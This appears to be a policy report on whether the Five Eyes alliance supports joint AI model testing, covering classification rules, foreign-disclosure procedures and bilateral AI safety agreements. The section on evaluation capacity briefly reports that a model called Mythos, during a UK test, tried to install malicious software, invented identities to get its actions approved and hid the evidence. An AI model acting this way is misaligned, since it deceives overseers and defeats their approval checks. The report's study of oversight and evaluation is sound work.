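# The Five Eyes Alliance and the Sharing of AI Evaluation Capacity

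## The Five Eyes alliance and what it takes to test an AI model

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It deals mainly in signals intelligence, which is information gathered by intercepting foreign communications. The name comes from a marking on secret papers that reserved them for the eyes of officials from the five countries. Since 2023, four of the five governments have set up civilian bodies to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and in 2024 the American and British bodies jointly tested two models before their release. Whether this joint testing is a product of the intelligence alliance depends on what the alliance shares and what testing an AI model requires.

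### From a two-party agreement to five members

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy each formed their own signals intelligence ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and the United States signed a peacetime successor, then called BRUSA, on 5 March 1946, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) page that publishes the declassified papers. The British asked for the present name, UKUSA, which came into use in 1954, according to Lux Ex Umbra (2008), a blog on Canadian signals intelligence.

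Dates for the other three members vary. NSA gives 1948 for Canada and 1956 for Australia and New Zealand, while Lux Ex Umbra points to a separate US–Canadian agreement of 1949. One reason may be that the three did not join as equals. The revised text of 1955–56, which NSA released as *UKUSA Agreement* (2010), still has only two parties. It treats the other three as collaborating Commonwealth countries, neither parties nor outsiders, and records the formal assurances each gave London about handling the material. Canada had its own national signals centre in Ottawa, while Australia and New Zealand worked through a joint organisation in Melbourne that also had British staff.

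The two principals' 1950s agreement is broad, covering intercepted traffic, captured documents and equipment, traffic analysis, codebreaking, translation, and information about how foreign states organise their communications. Each side supplies its raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". A party needs the other's agreement to withhold an intelligence product, but to withhold a method or technique it need only notify the other and describe roughly what it is withholding. So even in the closest intelligence partnership on record, know-how was easier to withhold than results, and expertise in testing AI models is mostly know-how.

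The agreement covers only communications intelligence, so it doesn't oblige anyone to share an AI test. It also routes all dealings through the two countries' signals intelligence boards, so neither side may bypass its partner's board to make arrangements in this field with another authority in the partner's government. If the same channel still applies, a civilian AI institute in London would get NSA material through Britain's signals agency rather than directly from the NSA.

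Britain's GCHQ did not officially acknowledge the Five Eyes agreement until 2006, as the Associated Press reported in *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, and the text came out only in 2010. The campaign group Privacy International then sued for newer records. Its *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes the five countries as still exchanging by default all the signals intelligence they gather, along with methods and techniques, but the group had not seen the agreement now in force. Arguments based on the 1950s text rely on an earlier version of the present rules.

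Each member now takes part through one main agency:

- the United States through NSA;
- the United Kingdom through Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ);
- Canada through the Communications Security Establishment (CSE);
- Australia through the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD);
- New Zealand through the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB).

All five agencies intercept other people's communications and defend their own country's networks. AI is most obviously relevant to the defensive work, since a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders.

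### The five parts of evaluation capacity

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models. Researchers remove many of the restrictions on the public version of a model, then set it hard tasks, such as a cyber security puzzle or a job that needs a long chain of reasoning. They give the developer their findings so that it can strengthen its safeguards before release. The institute does not approve or ban models. In one recent test, Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

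A government that wants to run tests like this on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, needs five things.

- Model access. The developer has to let the testers in, ideally before release and with the safeguards turned down. The terms are commercially confidential, but they are not state secrets.
- Test tasks, with a way to score them. Many are public. Testers keep others unpublished so that the answers do not leak into a model's training data, which is ordinary exam security. A task becomes classified when it contains something secret, such as a software flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about.
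- Staff who can build the tasks, run them and tell a real ability from a fluke. Their skills are not secret, though some of them need security clearances if they are to handle secret tasks.
- Computing facilities, including sealed-off networks in which a model can attack something without doing harm. Standard hardware will do until a classified task has to run on it, at which point the whole system needs official approval to hold secrets.
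- Threat knowledge, which means knowing what real attackers can already do and where they get stuck. Some of it comes from published research and security companies. The most sensitive part comes from intelligence and weapons agencies, and they normally classify it.

Governments seldom explain how they classify test material, so this division is partly inferred from what secrecy rules are meant to protect. If it is roughly right, threat knowledge is secret from the start, and the other parts become secret only when testers use that knowledge in them. A competent institute could do a great deal without threat knowledge, but it would struggle to judge how much a result matters. For example, if a model breaks into a simulated company network, that is alarming if criminal groups cannot do the same today, but much less so if they do it every week. An intelligence agency may be the only body that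 knows which is true.

A new institute's obstacles tend to be administrative, and an intelligence alliance does little to speed up public-sector hiring. In a planning note on the Australian institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) attributed the remaining delay to buying computer systems, recruiting people on merit, and a slowdown over the December–January holidays. It expected in-house testing of frontier AI to start by 30 April 2026.

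### Three meanings of "access"

Reports that a government "has access" to a model can refer to different things, and much confusion about the Five Eyes comes from conflating them.

Defensive access is permission to use a restricted model to find and fix security flaws. The leading example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations use of its restricted Mythos models for this purpose. An organisation with defensive access learns about security flaws in its own systems, but it may learn very little about whether the model is safe to release, because nobody has asked it to find out and it may have no say in how the safeguards are set.

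Pre-deployment evaluation access lets a testing body examine a model before its public release. In Britain, this access rests on voluntary agreements with developers, as the Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Such agreements can lapse. In September 2026, according to the same report, the White House reportedly asked two American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete.

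Testers gain access to classified expertise when an agency tells them something secret, such as how a hostile state's hackers work or at which step most people who try to make a weapon fail. This need not involve a model. Under a rule called originator control, the state that produced the secret decides who hears it, so an AI company cannot grant this access.

A speech that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave on 12 October 2026 shows how easily defensive use, evaluation and the sharing of secrets can be confused. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he announced the urgent defensive use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after such models had found more than 400 software flaws in internal hackathons. He also said that UK AISI had resumed evaluating frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Neither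 announcement is evidence that anyone shared a secret. A hospital could have defensive access to a model without having any security-cleared staff, and a university laboratory could evaluate an unreleased model without any contact with intelligence agencies.

### Who does the testing in each country

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute the same month, within the standards agency NIST. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial online reference work, gives that date and says the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. Both bodies continued testing models after "safety"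 was dropped from their names.

Canada launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024. Its initials, CAISI, are also those of the American centre, so the two are easily confused. When Australia announced that it would set up its own institute, Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* listed Canada, Japan and the European Union among the governments that already had such a body. Neither Japan nor the EU belongs to the Five Eyes, so the decision to found an institute does not depend on membership.

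The Australian institute opened later than planned. The government announced it on 25 November 2025 and expected it to start work in early 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. On 25 May 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced a cooperation agreement between the institute and UK AISI, but still described the institute as "currently being established" in its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The institute became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The April date for in-house testing had therefore probably slipped. By July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, was calling the institute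 "a national testing capability", as quoted in Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026).

Australia's position may soon get stronger. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and proposed a new regulator to enforce them, with technical help from the institute. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There is no draft bill yet, and the government has not said which companies or models the duties would cover. If the plan becomes law, Australia would get access to models through its own legislation and companies' desire to operate in its market. This route doesn't depend on intelligence ties, so a country outside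 the alliance could copy it.

New Zealand appears to have had no body for testing AI models during the 2026 election campaign, though the evidence is indirect. In September, academics were calling for a national AI office or institute, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*. The opposition Labour Party promised an Office of AI the same month. FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) describes an office that would coordinate policy and develop standards, but does not mention testing models. In October, ACT party leader David Seymour said that "somebody in government" should be in charge of AI policy, a remark that the Otago Daily Times analysed in *AI enters election campaign arena*. These proposals would make little sense if the country already had a national AI body. A new government could create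 one.

Yet New Zealand's security agency, GCSB, is working on frontier AI. Its National Cyber Security Centre published advice for government agencies, *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era*, in June 2026. Later that month the centre's head joined her four counterparts in warning about AI and cyber risk, which the centre announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). New Zealand therefore has the intelligence ties and takes part in the alliance's public work on AI, but it has no civilian institute to bring to a joint test, which shows that membership alone does not produce evaluation capacity.

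### The claim, and what would count for or against it

The New Zealand case does not rule out the weaker claim that, among governments that can test models, intelligence ties are the basis for joint testing and early access to models. On this view, the five countries share evaluation work because they already trust one another with secrets, and other countries struggle to get comparable expertise because they are not trusted in the same way.

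The American and British partnership alone doesn't show whether intelligence ties lead countries to test AI models together. In 2024 the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly, share model access and exchange experts, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Britain is a very close intelligence partner of the United States, which could explain the agreement. But Britain also founded its institute in the same month as the Americans and had early agreements with the leading developers, nearly all of them American companies, which could explain it too. Canada and Australia are more informative cases because they have the intelligence ties without the head start.

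Evidence that an intelligence agency supplied tasks or threat knowledge to a joint test, on terms open only to the five members, would strongly support the claim. The claim would also be stronger if Canada or Australia received material that a better-equipped institute outside the alliance had requested but not received, or if Washington exempted its Five Eyes partners when it restricted access to models. It would be weaker if outsiders such as Japan or the EU had access to models on the same terms as Canada and Australia, or if US restrictions affected Britain as much as everyone else. It would also be weaker if joint tests used unclassified tasks and included outsiders, as those of the International Network of national testing bodies might.

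These kinds of evidence differ in strength. An agency that contributes secret expertise to a test has strong reason not to disclose it, so a published report that mentions no such help is only weak evidence that there was none. An interruption of access or a joint test with a country outside the alliance is much harder to hide.

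## Rules on who may receive classified expertise

An agency that wanted to put secret expertise into a joint AI test would have to follow largely public rules. The American rules matter most, because the leading frontier developers are mostly American and the United States has the largest intelligence agencies of the five. A secret can leave the United States only with several separate permissions. Five Eyes membership makes some of them easier to get but doesn't replace any.

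### How a secret crosses a border

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no later order appears to have replaced, sets the basic American rules for classifying information. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, if it belongs to one of eight subject categories, and if the official can describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The official classifies it as Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

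Two of the eight categories closely fit AI testing: the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. An official may also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. A few hundred biology questions, each answerable from a textbook, could be classified this way if the selection showed which steps American weapons experts think are hardest.

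The author marks the document, and the marking largely determines how it can be shared abroad. NOFORN bars every foreign recipient. REL TO, a releasability marking, is followed by codes for the countries whose cleared officials may receive the document. The code FVEY covers all five members. ORCON requires anyone holding the document to get the originating agency's approval before passing it on.

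The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the main directive on sharing with foreigners, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, in March 2013. *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2015) reported that it became public in October 2015. Under the directive, an official who holds a REL TO document may pass it to the listed countries without asking its author. If a recent document has no control marking, a disclosure officer must first approve its release. If the marking calls for prior authorisation, the holder's agency must ask the agency that wrote the document. That agency should normally answer within seven working days, give written reasons for any refusal and consider alternative wording. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes.

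ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* sets two main tests for a release, neither of which mentions the Five Eyes. First, sharing must bring the United States an identifiable benefit, such as support for an alliance or information of similar value in return. Second, the recipient must be likely to protect the material, which means guarding it about as well as the United States does, using it only for the stated purpose, and not passing it on unless the originating agency agrees.

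Even when a state may receive classified information, each person who sees it must also qualify. Under the 2009 order, that person needs a favourable clearance decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Foreign officials normally get their clearances from their own government, and the United States relies on that vetting under a security agreement between the two governments. The United States and the United Kingdom signed theirs in 1961. Privacy International calls that agreement a rare glimpse of the "third party rule", which bars the recipient of a secret from giving it to anyone else without the sender's consent. Such agreements set the terms for protecting whatever the two sides exchange, but they do not generally oblige either side to exchange anything.

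Buildings and networks need approval too. Nobody may take classified material off official premises without authorisation, and US agencies must keep unauthorised people out of any computer system that handles it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum designated the NSA as national manager for the security of these systems, according to Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The need for an approved system may be the most awkward requirement for an AI test, because testers have to give the model the secret question. If the model runs on a developer's ordinary servers, anyone who can read the logs can see the question. The developer would have to install a copy of the model on a government system or run its own approved system with cleared staff.

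Originator control still applies after a secret has been shared. Someone who summarises a classified document has to carry its markings over to the summary, so a report on a classified test may itself be classified. The rule also binds US agencies, which may not release another government's intelligence without its consent. The UKUSA agreement had a similar rule from the start. According to the Associated Press, each party undertook in 1946 to get the other's agreement before taking any action with a third party, and both promised to keep the agreement itself secret from outsiders. Australia and New Zealand had some arrangements of their own. The catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement (Third Edition)* lists an appendix on security and dissemination, and a separate annexure on arrangements affecting those two countries.

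### Cyber, biological and nuclear knowledge

The route also depends on the subject. ODNI's directive covers intelligence, but it excludes classified military information, which has its own National Disclosure Policy, and nuclear weapons data, which comes under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A thorough set of AI tests could draw on all three kinds of information.

Cyber knowledge is probably the easiest kind to share within the alliance. Much of it comes from signals intelligence, so the UKUSA arrangements apply and all five countries are normally eligible to receive it. They may still not receive it, because techniques are easier to withhold than reports, and an agency that knows of an unpatched software flaw has good reason to keep it to itself.

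The United States is now building secret cyber tests for AI. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to benchmark the cyber abilities of AI models and lets the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order provides for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers where appropriate, but it has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. An ally that wanted the test questions would have to get them under the ordinary rules.

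The rules for sharing chemical and biological knowledge are more scattered. An intelligence report on another country's weapons programme falls under ODNI's directive. A military laboratory's own findings, such as how long an agent survives in air, would normally count as military information and fall under the disclosure policy. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia have a long-standing memorandum on research into chemical, biological and radiological defence. New Zealand did not originally join it, but takes part in the five countries' broader cooperation on defence science, so it can still receive particular findings.

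Nuclear weapons knowledge has the strictest rules. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, data on weapon design is secret from the moment it is created, even if no official has classified it. The United States can share it with a foreign government only under an agreement for cooperation. In 1958 Congress amended the act to permit exchanges of weapon design information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain met this condition, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. They removed its expiry date in 2024.

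Canada and Australia have older, narrower agreements with the United States on atomic information, which cover areas such as defence planning and training but not weapon design. Australia's more recent agreements under AUKUS, its submarine partnership with Britain and the United States, cover naval reactors, so they would not help an Australian institute judge whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon was correct.

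| Subject | Main US rules | Britain | Canada and Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Executive order, ODNI directive and UKUSA | Normally eligible | Normally eligible | Normally eligible |
| Chemical and biological defence | Disclosure policy for military research, ODNI directive for intelligence | Research exchange under the four-country memorandum | Research exchange under the four-country memorandum | Outside the original memorandum, other channels possible |
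| Nuclear weapon design | Atomic Energy Act | Eligible under the 1958 agreement | Not eligible | Not eligible |

All five members therefore share cyber secrets, closer to four share chemical and biological defence research, and two share secrets about nuclear weapon design. If joint AI testing depends on shared secrets, Britain should be able to join kinds of test that are closed to Canada and Australia. A difference between British and Australian access would fit this explanation, but Britain's head start in testing could explain it equally well.

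### A test question sent to London, Canberra and Paris

Suppose the NSA has found a flaw in the control software of a water plant and writes a test question that asks a model to find the flaw and take over the pumps. The agency classifies the question as Secret and marks it REL TO USA, GBR. Suppose also that the question counts as intelligence, so ODNI's directive applies to it.

The NSA can send the question to GCHQ, Britain's signals agency, over an approved network without further permission, because the marking names Britain. GCHQ can then show it to a tester at UK AISI who has a clearance, a need to know and an approved room to work in, if the NSA sent it for that purpose. If the NSA instead sent it to help GCHQ protect British water companies, testing an AI model with it is a new use and needs the NSA's approval. The NSA must also approve telling the model's developer about the flaw,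 because the developer is another party, even if it is an American company.

Australia's signals agency, ASD, cannot get the question from GCHQ, however closely the two work together, because the marking leaves Australia out. ASD has to ask the NSA, which can then add Australia to the marking. If the author had marked the question FVEY at the start, ASD would not have needed to ask. The practical value of membership is that an author can use this one marking to make a document releasable to all four allies. If GCHQ improves the question with secret knowledge of its own, the new version contains British material, so the NSA needs Britain's consent before sending it to ASD.

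Sharing with France would be harder, though not impossible. ODNI's directive provides for requests by US government organisations, so the French would need an American sponsor, perhaps the testing centre CAISI, to make their case to the NSA. The agency would consider what the United States might get in return and how well the French would protect the question.

The United States could also offer France less than a copy of the test question. ODNI distinguishes disclosure, which means showing a secret to a foreign official, from release, which means letting the official keep it. A French tester might therefore watch the test at an American site but leave without a copy of the question. Alternatively, the NSA could write a similarly difficult question about an invented flaw and classify it at a lower level or not at all. This version might measure the model's ability nearly as well without revealing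 the real flaw to France.

A question about nuclear weapon design could go to Britain under the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement, but not to Australia or France, regardless of how its author marked it.

### Why a security agreement may not be enough

Dozens of governments outside the Five Eyes, including those of France and Japan, have security agreements with the United States. Such an agreement helps a country show that it will protect a secret, but the country must also show that giving it the secret would benefit the United States. The Five Eyes countries can always point to the large volume of signals intelligence they already supply in return. Other countries may have to make a new case for each request.

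Pooling intelligence among the five also makes it harder to share with a sixth country, because each government can block the release of what it contributed. An American report may contain British and Australian intelligence, and Washington would need consent from both governments before giving those parts to Tokyo.

Countries outside the Five Eyes can still receive a great deal of intelligence. The United States shares intelligence through BICES, a network that began with NATO and now extends beyond it, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners*. More than twenty countries exchange intelligence on extremists through a centre in Jordan. In 2025 the CIA said it had helped Germany foil a Russian assassination plot and had given Austria intelligence that disrupted a planned attack.

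The German and Austrian cases, however, each concerned a particular threat. They fit ODNI's policy of sharing for a specific purpose and, generally, for a limited time. The ability to design good AI tests is general and lasting, so sharing it suits a standing relationship better. A country such as Japan could well receive an urgent warning about an AI-assisted attack but never the method American testers used to anticipate it.

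Under the June 2026 order, developers would voluntarily give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Seven working days would take up about a third of that period. If an ally needs a separate decision on each test question, the model may be released before the ally can run the test, even if every request is approved.

### Limits inside the alliance

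A member can lose some access to intelligence over an unrelated dispute, without anyone accusing it of leaking. In 1985 New Zealand's government refused a visit by an American warship because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand, and in 1986 it suspended its security obligations to the country under the ANZUS treaty. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes and its signals agency kept working with its partners, but it received less American intelligence than the other members. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable, full access was restored in 2009, more than twenty years after the dispute began.

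A more recent case affected all four partners. On 20 July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, reportedly ordered agencies to mark all intelligence and analysis on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks NOFORN. CBS News' *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners* cites several unnamed officials. ODNI referred questions to the White House, which did not respond, so the order has not been officially confirmed. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, and it is unclear whether her order still applies.

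Former officials disagree about how unusual the order was. Sam Vinograd, a former homeland security official, warned that partners who felt shut out might withhold their own intelligence. Ezra Cohen, a former acting head of intelligence policy at the Pentagon, called the criticism "a little bit like faux outrage". He said the five countries had always kept secrets from each other where their interests diverged, and plenty of material was for British or Australian eyes only. If Cohen is right, the order followed past practice, and membership alone does not guarantee any of the five access to a particular secret.

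Canada's position became less certain in November 2026. US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth restricted dealings with the Canadian military in a classified memo, according to a Washington Post report that Newsday republished as *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026). The Post had not seen the memo. The New Indian Express' *Pentagon moves to restrict US-Canada defense ties* (2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that it "does not impact defense intelligence cooperation". Senator Mike Rounds said that it did not change formal activity but discouraged informal and social contact without permission. Limits on informal contact could still affect testing if they spread to civilian bodies, since experts share a lot of know-how in conversation.

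The Post also quoted an anonymous official from one of the Five Eyes countries, who had seen no formal sign of a change in sharing but said that the Americans had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms". One such remark can't establish a trend, but it illustrates why formal rules are an incomplete guide to what is shared. Officials can reduce sharing by marking fewer documents for release, without changing any rule.

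The partners withhold intelligence from Washington too. Britain reportedly suspended some intelligence sharing in 2025 because it believed American strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean broke international law, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). The later American restrictions on AI models are separate, since a government can cut off access to a model while still sharing intelligence.

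### Do governments simply waive the rules?

This procedure is a fairly weak constraint, because governments can often set it aside when they want to share. Under the 2009 order, the President can direct the release of a secret to a foreign government. ODNI's directive even allows release to a recipient whose safeguards are probably inadequate, in exceptional cases where the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage.

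The United States has shared intelligence outside the Five Eyes when its leaders wanted to. Ukraine is not a member, but Washington has given it intelligence support. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* describes that support as vital. Washington briefly suspended it in March 2025. If American leaders badly wanted Japan or France to have classified AI tests, they could probably arrange it for most subjects.

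But in most of these cases, American officials are using the wide discretion the rules give them, not waiving the rules. The recipient of a secret does not have this discretion. A British tester cannot waive the rule to share an American secret with a French colleague, and American officials likewise cannot waive it for a secret that came from Britain.

The emergency exception is narrow. Under the 2009 order, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify if there is an imminent threat to life or if the defence of the homeland requires it. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. ODNI has separate guidance for foreign cases, *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*. A planned test before a product launch would probably not qualify, but a model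 already helping attackers break into hospitals might.

Nuclear weapon design is the clearest case in which exceptions are not routine, because a statute restricts sharing it. An intelligence chief cannot waive the restriction, and a new agreement for cooperation has to go before Congress. For other subjects, it is hard to say how routine exceptions are. US intelligence agencies must record their foreign disclosure decisions but do not normally publish them, so outsiders cannot compare how often Australia and France have their requests granted.

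## What the agreements between the five governments commit them to

A handful of documents published since 2024 set out what the five governments have promised to share about AI testing. Most describe memoranda of understanding, which record what governments intend to do and normally create no legal duties. None of the published terms requires one government to give another a model, a test or secret information. Only one document, a British–Canadian statement of October 2026, provides for sharing information on AI security through Five Eyes channels.

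### The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety in Washington on 1 April 2024. Britain published a summary the next day, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). It lists five things that the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to do:

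- develop a common approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- work together on technical research;
- explore staff exchanges;
- share information about all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

The joint test of a publicly accessible model is the only commitment that includes a number. It is a modest commitment, because anyone can use such a model and testing it requires no early access or secret information. Later that year, the institutes went further and jointly tested two models before release.

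The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, adds that the partnership took effect immediately. In it, Raimondo says the work will cover risks to national security and to society more broadly. But neither government's account mentions classified information, security clearances or intelligence agencies. The phrase "national laws and regulations" would include secrecy laws, so an American tester would still need all the usual permissions to send classified information to London. The memorandum doesn't create a new way to share such information or rule out the existing ones.

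The two governments also promised to develop similar collaborations with other countries. Donelan repeated this promise two weeks later in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). She described the memorandum as a basis for wider cooperation, which Britain would pursue with individual countries and at international meetings such as the AI summit it was about to host with South Korea.

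### Why the memorandum mentions contracts

Companies own the models, so an institute normally needs a developer's agreement to test one before release. That agreement can limit who uses the model, what testers record and who sees the results. If a developer let UK AISI test an unreleased model on condition that the findings stay within the institute, UK AISI would need the developer's consent to send them to its American partner, even if both governments wanted them shared. Without that consent, the American institute would have to negotiate its own access.

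In practice, companies make separate arrangements with the two institutes. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to provide models to both for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft is working with the American institute on methods for finding unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, including shared datasets and workflows. It is studying with the British institute how to evaluate high-risk abilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

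These contracts make it harder for outsiders to tell whether two governments are sharing anything, because if a company gives both institutes the same model, each can test it without the other's help. The contracts also work much like originator control, except that the company has the control that would otherwise belong to the government that produced the secret. Five Eyes membership gives a government no rights under a company's contract, and governments outside the alliance can try to negotiate contracts too.

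### The comparison with GCHQ and the NSA

Donelan told the Financial Times that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024). A-Team Insight, a trade publication, made the same comparison without naming a source, but it was probably repeating Donelan's remark rather than confirming it independently.

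Donelan signed the memorandum, so her remark is good evidence of how the British government saw the partnership, or at least how it wanted others to see it. She also had a reason to choose a flattering comparison. In the same interview, she said that the American decision to sign "speaks volumes for how we are leading the way on AI safety".

The published terms support part of the comparison. Like the signals intelligence agreement, the memorandum lets two specialised bodies work together directly and develop common methods. There is also a plan to exchange staff, as GCHQ and the NSA have long done.

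The 2024 memorandum differs from the 1950s UKUSA text on the points that make the intelligence partnership unusual. The UKUSA text makes sharing the default. The memorandum has no such default in its published terms, and it lets laws and contracts limit what the institutes share. The intelligence partners also promised to consult each other before dealing with outsiders, while the memorandum encourages both governments to find more partners.

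The intelligence partnership may have been a template for how the institutes would work together, but nothing published gives GCHQ or the NSA a role. Britain released only the "key elements" of the memorandum, so the full text could contain a clause on classified work.

According to SiliconANGLE, Donelan also said that Britain needed to work with the Americans because many of the most important AI companies are based in the United States, and Washington has more influence over them. That would be a good reason for any country to seek an agreement with Washington, whether or not it belonged to the Five Eyes.

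### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed a broader agreement on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Under one clause, CAISI and UK AISI are to work towards best practice in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

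This clause doesn't mention joint tests, access to unreleased models or classified work. The preamble calls the two countries each other's "most trusted security and defense partners", but the clause on the institutes doesn't build on that trust in any specific way.

The deal expressly creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can leave by giving written notice. The deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal.

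The United States used this link with trade within three months. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that officials confirmed in December 2025 that the United States had suspended the technology deal. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Britain had to make substantial progress in trade talks before work could resume. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that American frustrations included British rules on food and industrial goods.

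Talks tentatively restarted in February 2026, with a focus on civil nuclear power and fusion, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters repeated but could not immediately verify (*US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the revival was still only partial on 27 October. The two governments had not settled their disagreements over online safety rules and Britain's tax on large digital companies.

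Britain's intelligence ties did not prevent this agreement from being suspended over a trade dispute. But the suspension did not necessarily stop any testing, because under its terms the agreement is not meant to affect existing ones. The 2024 memorandum presumably remained in place.

In September 2026 the British and American defence ministries announced a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems, described in Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). It brings together the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The work could easily involve secrets, but its stated purpose is to protect infrastructure and develop military systems that work together, not to test companies' models before release.

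### Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain and Australia signed their memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, its aims are to share information on AI risks and testing practice, conduct joint research, and support the International Network of national testing bodies. The UK government's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, adds that the institutes will study how AI could be used in cyber-attacks and that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges.

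Neither account mentions classified work, access to models or a joint test of an unreleased model. The British announcement calls Australia a trusted partner and says that the agreement builds on the two countries' deep ties. But it also presents the agreement as one of several, since UK AISI already shares best practice with research bodies across the world's major economies. The aim of supporting the International Network also suggests that the agreement is part of wider cooperation, because that network includes countries outside the Five Eyes.

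Australia has a similar memorandum with Canada, announced during a visit by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney. The Australian Government's description covers exchanges of information on methods, tools and evaluations, joint research, and support for international guidelines, but again does not mention secrets.

Britain's arrangement with Canada is older and more concrete. The two governments announced it on 20 May 2024, six months before Canada launched its institute. They promised to arrange secondments and share computing resources, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). UK AISI would let the Canadians use part of its priority allocation on Britain's public AI computing facilities for joint research. Computing time may be more useful to a new institute than another promise to exchange information, and it requires no security clearance.

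Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London, as announced in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the renewed partnership puts more emphasis on sharing information about frontier risks and evaluation practice. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

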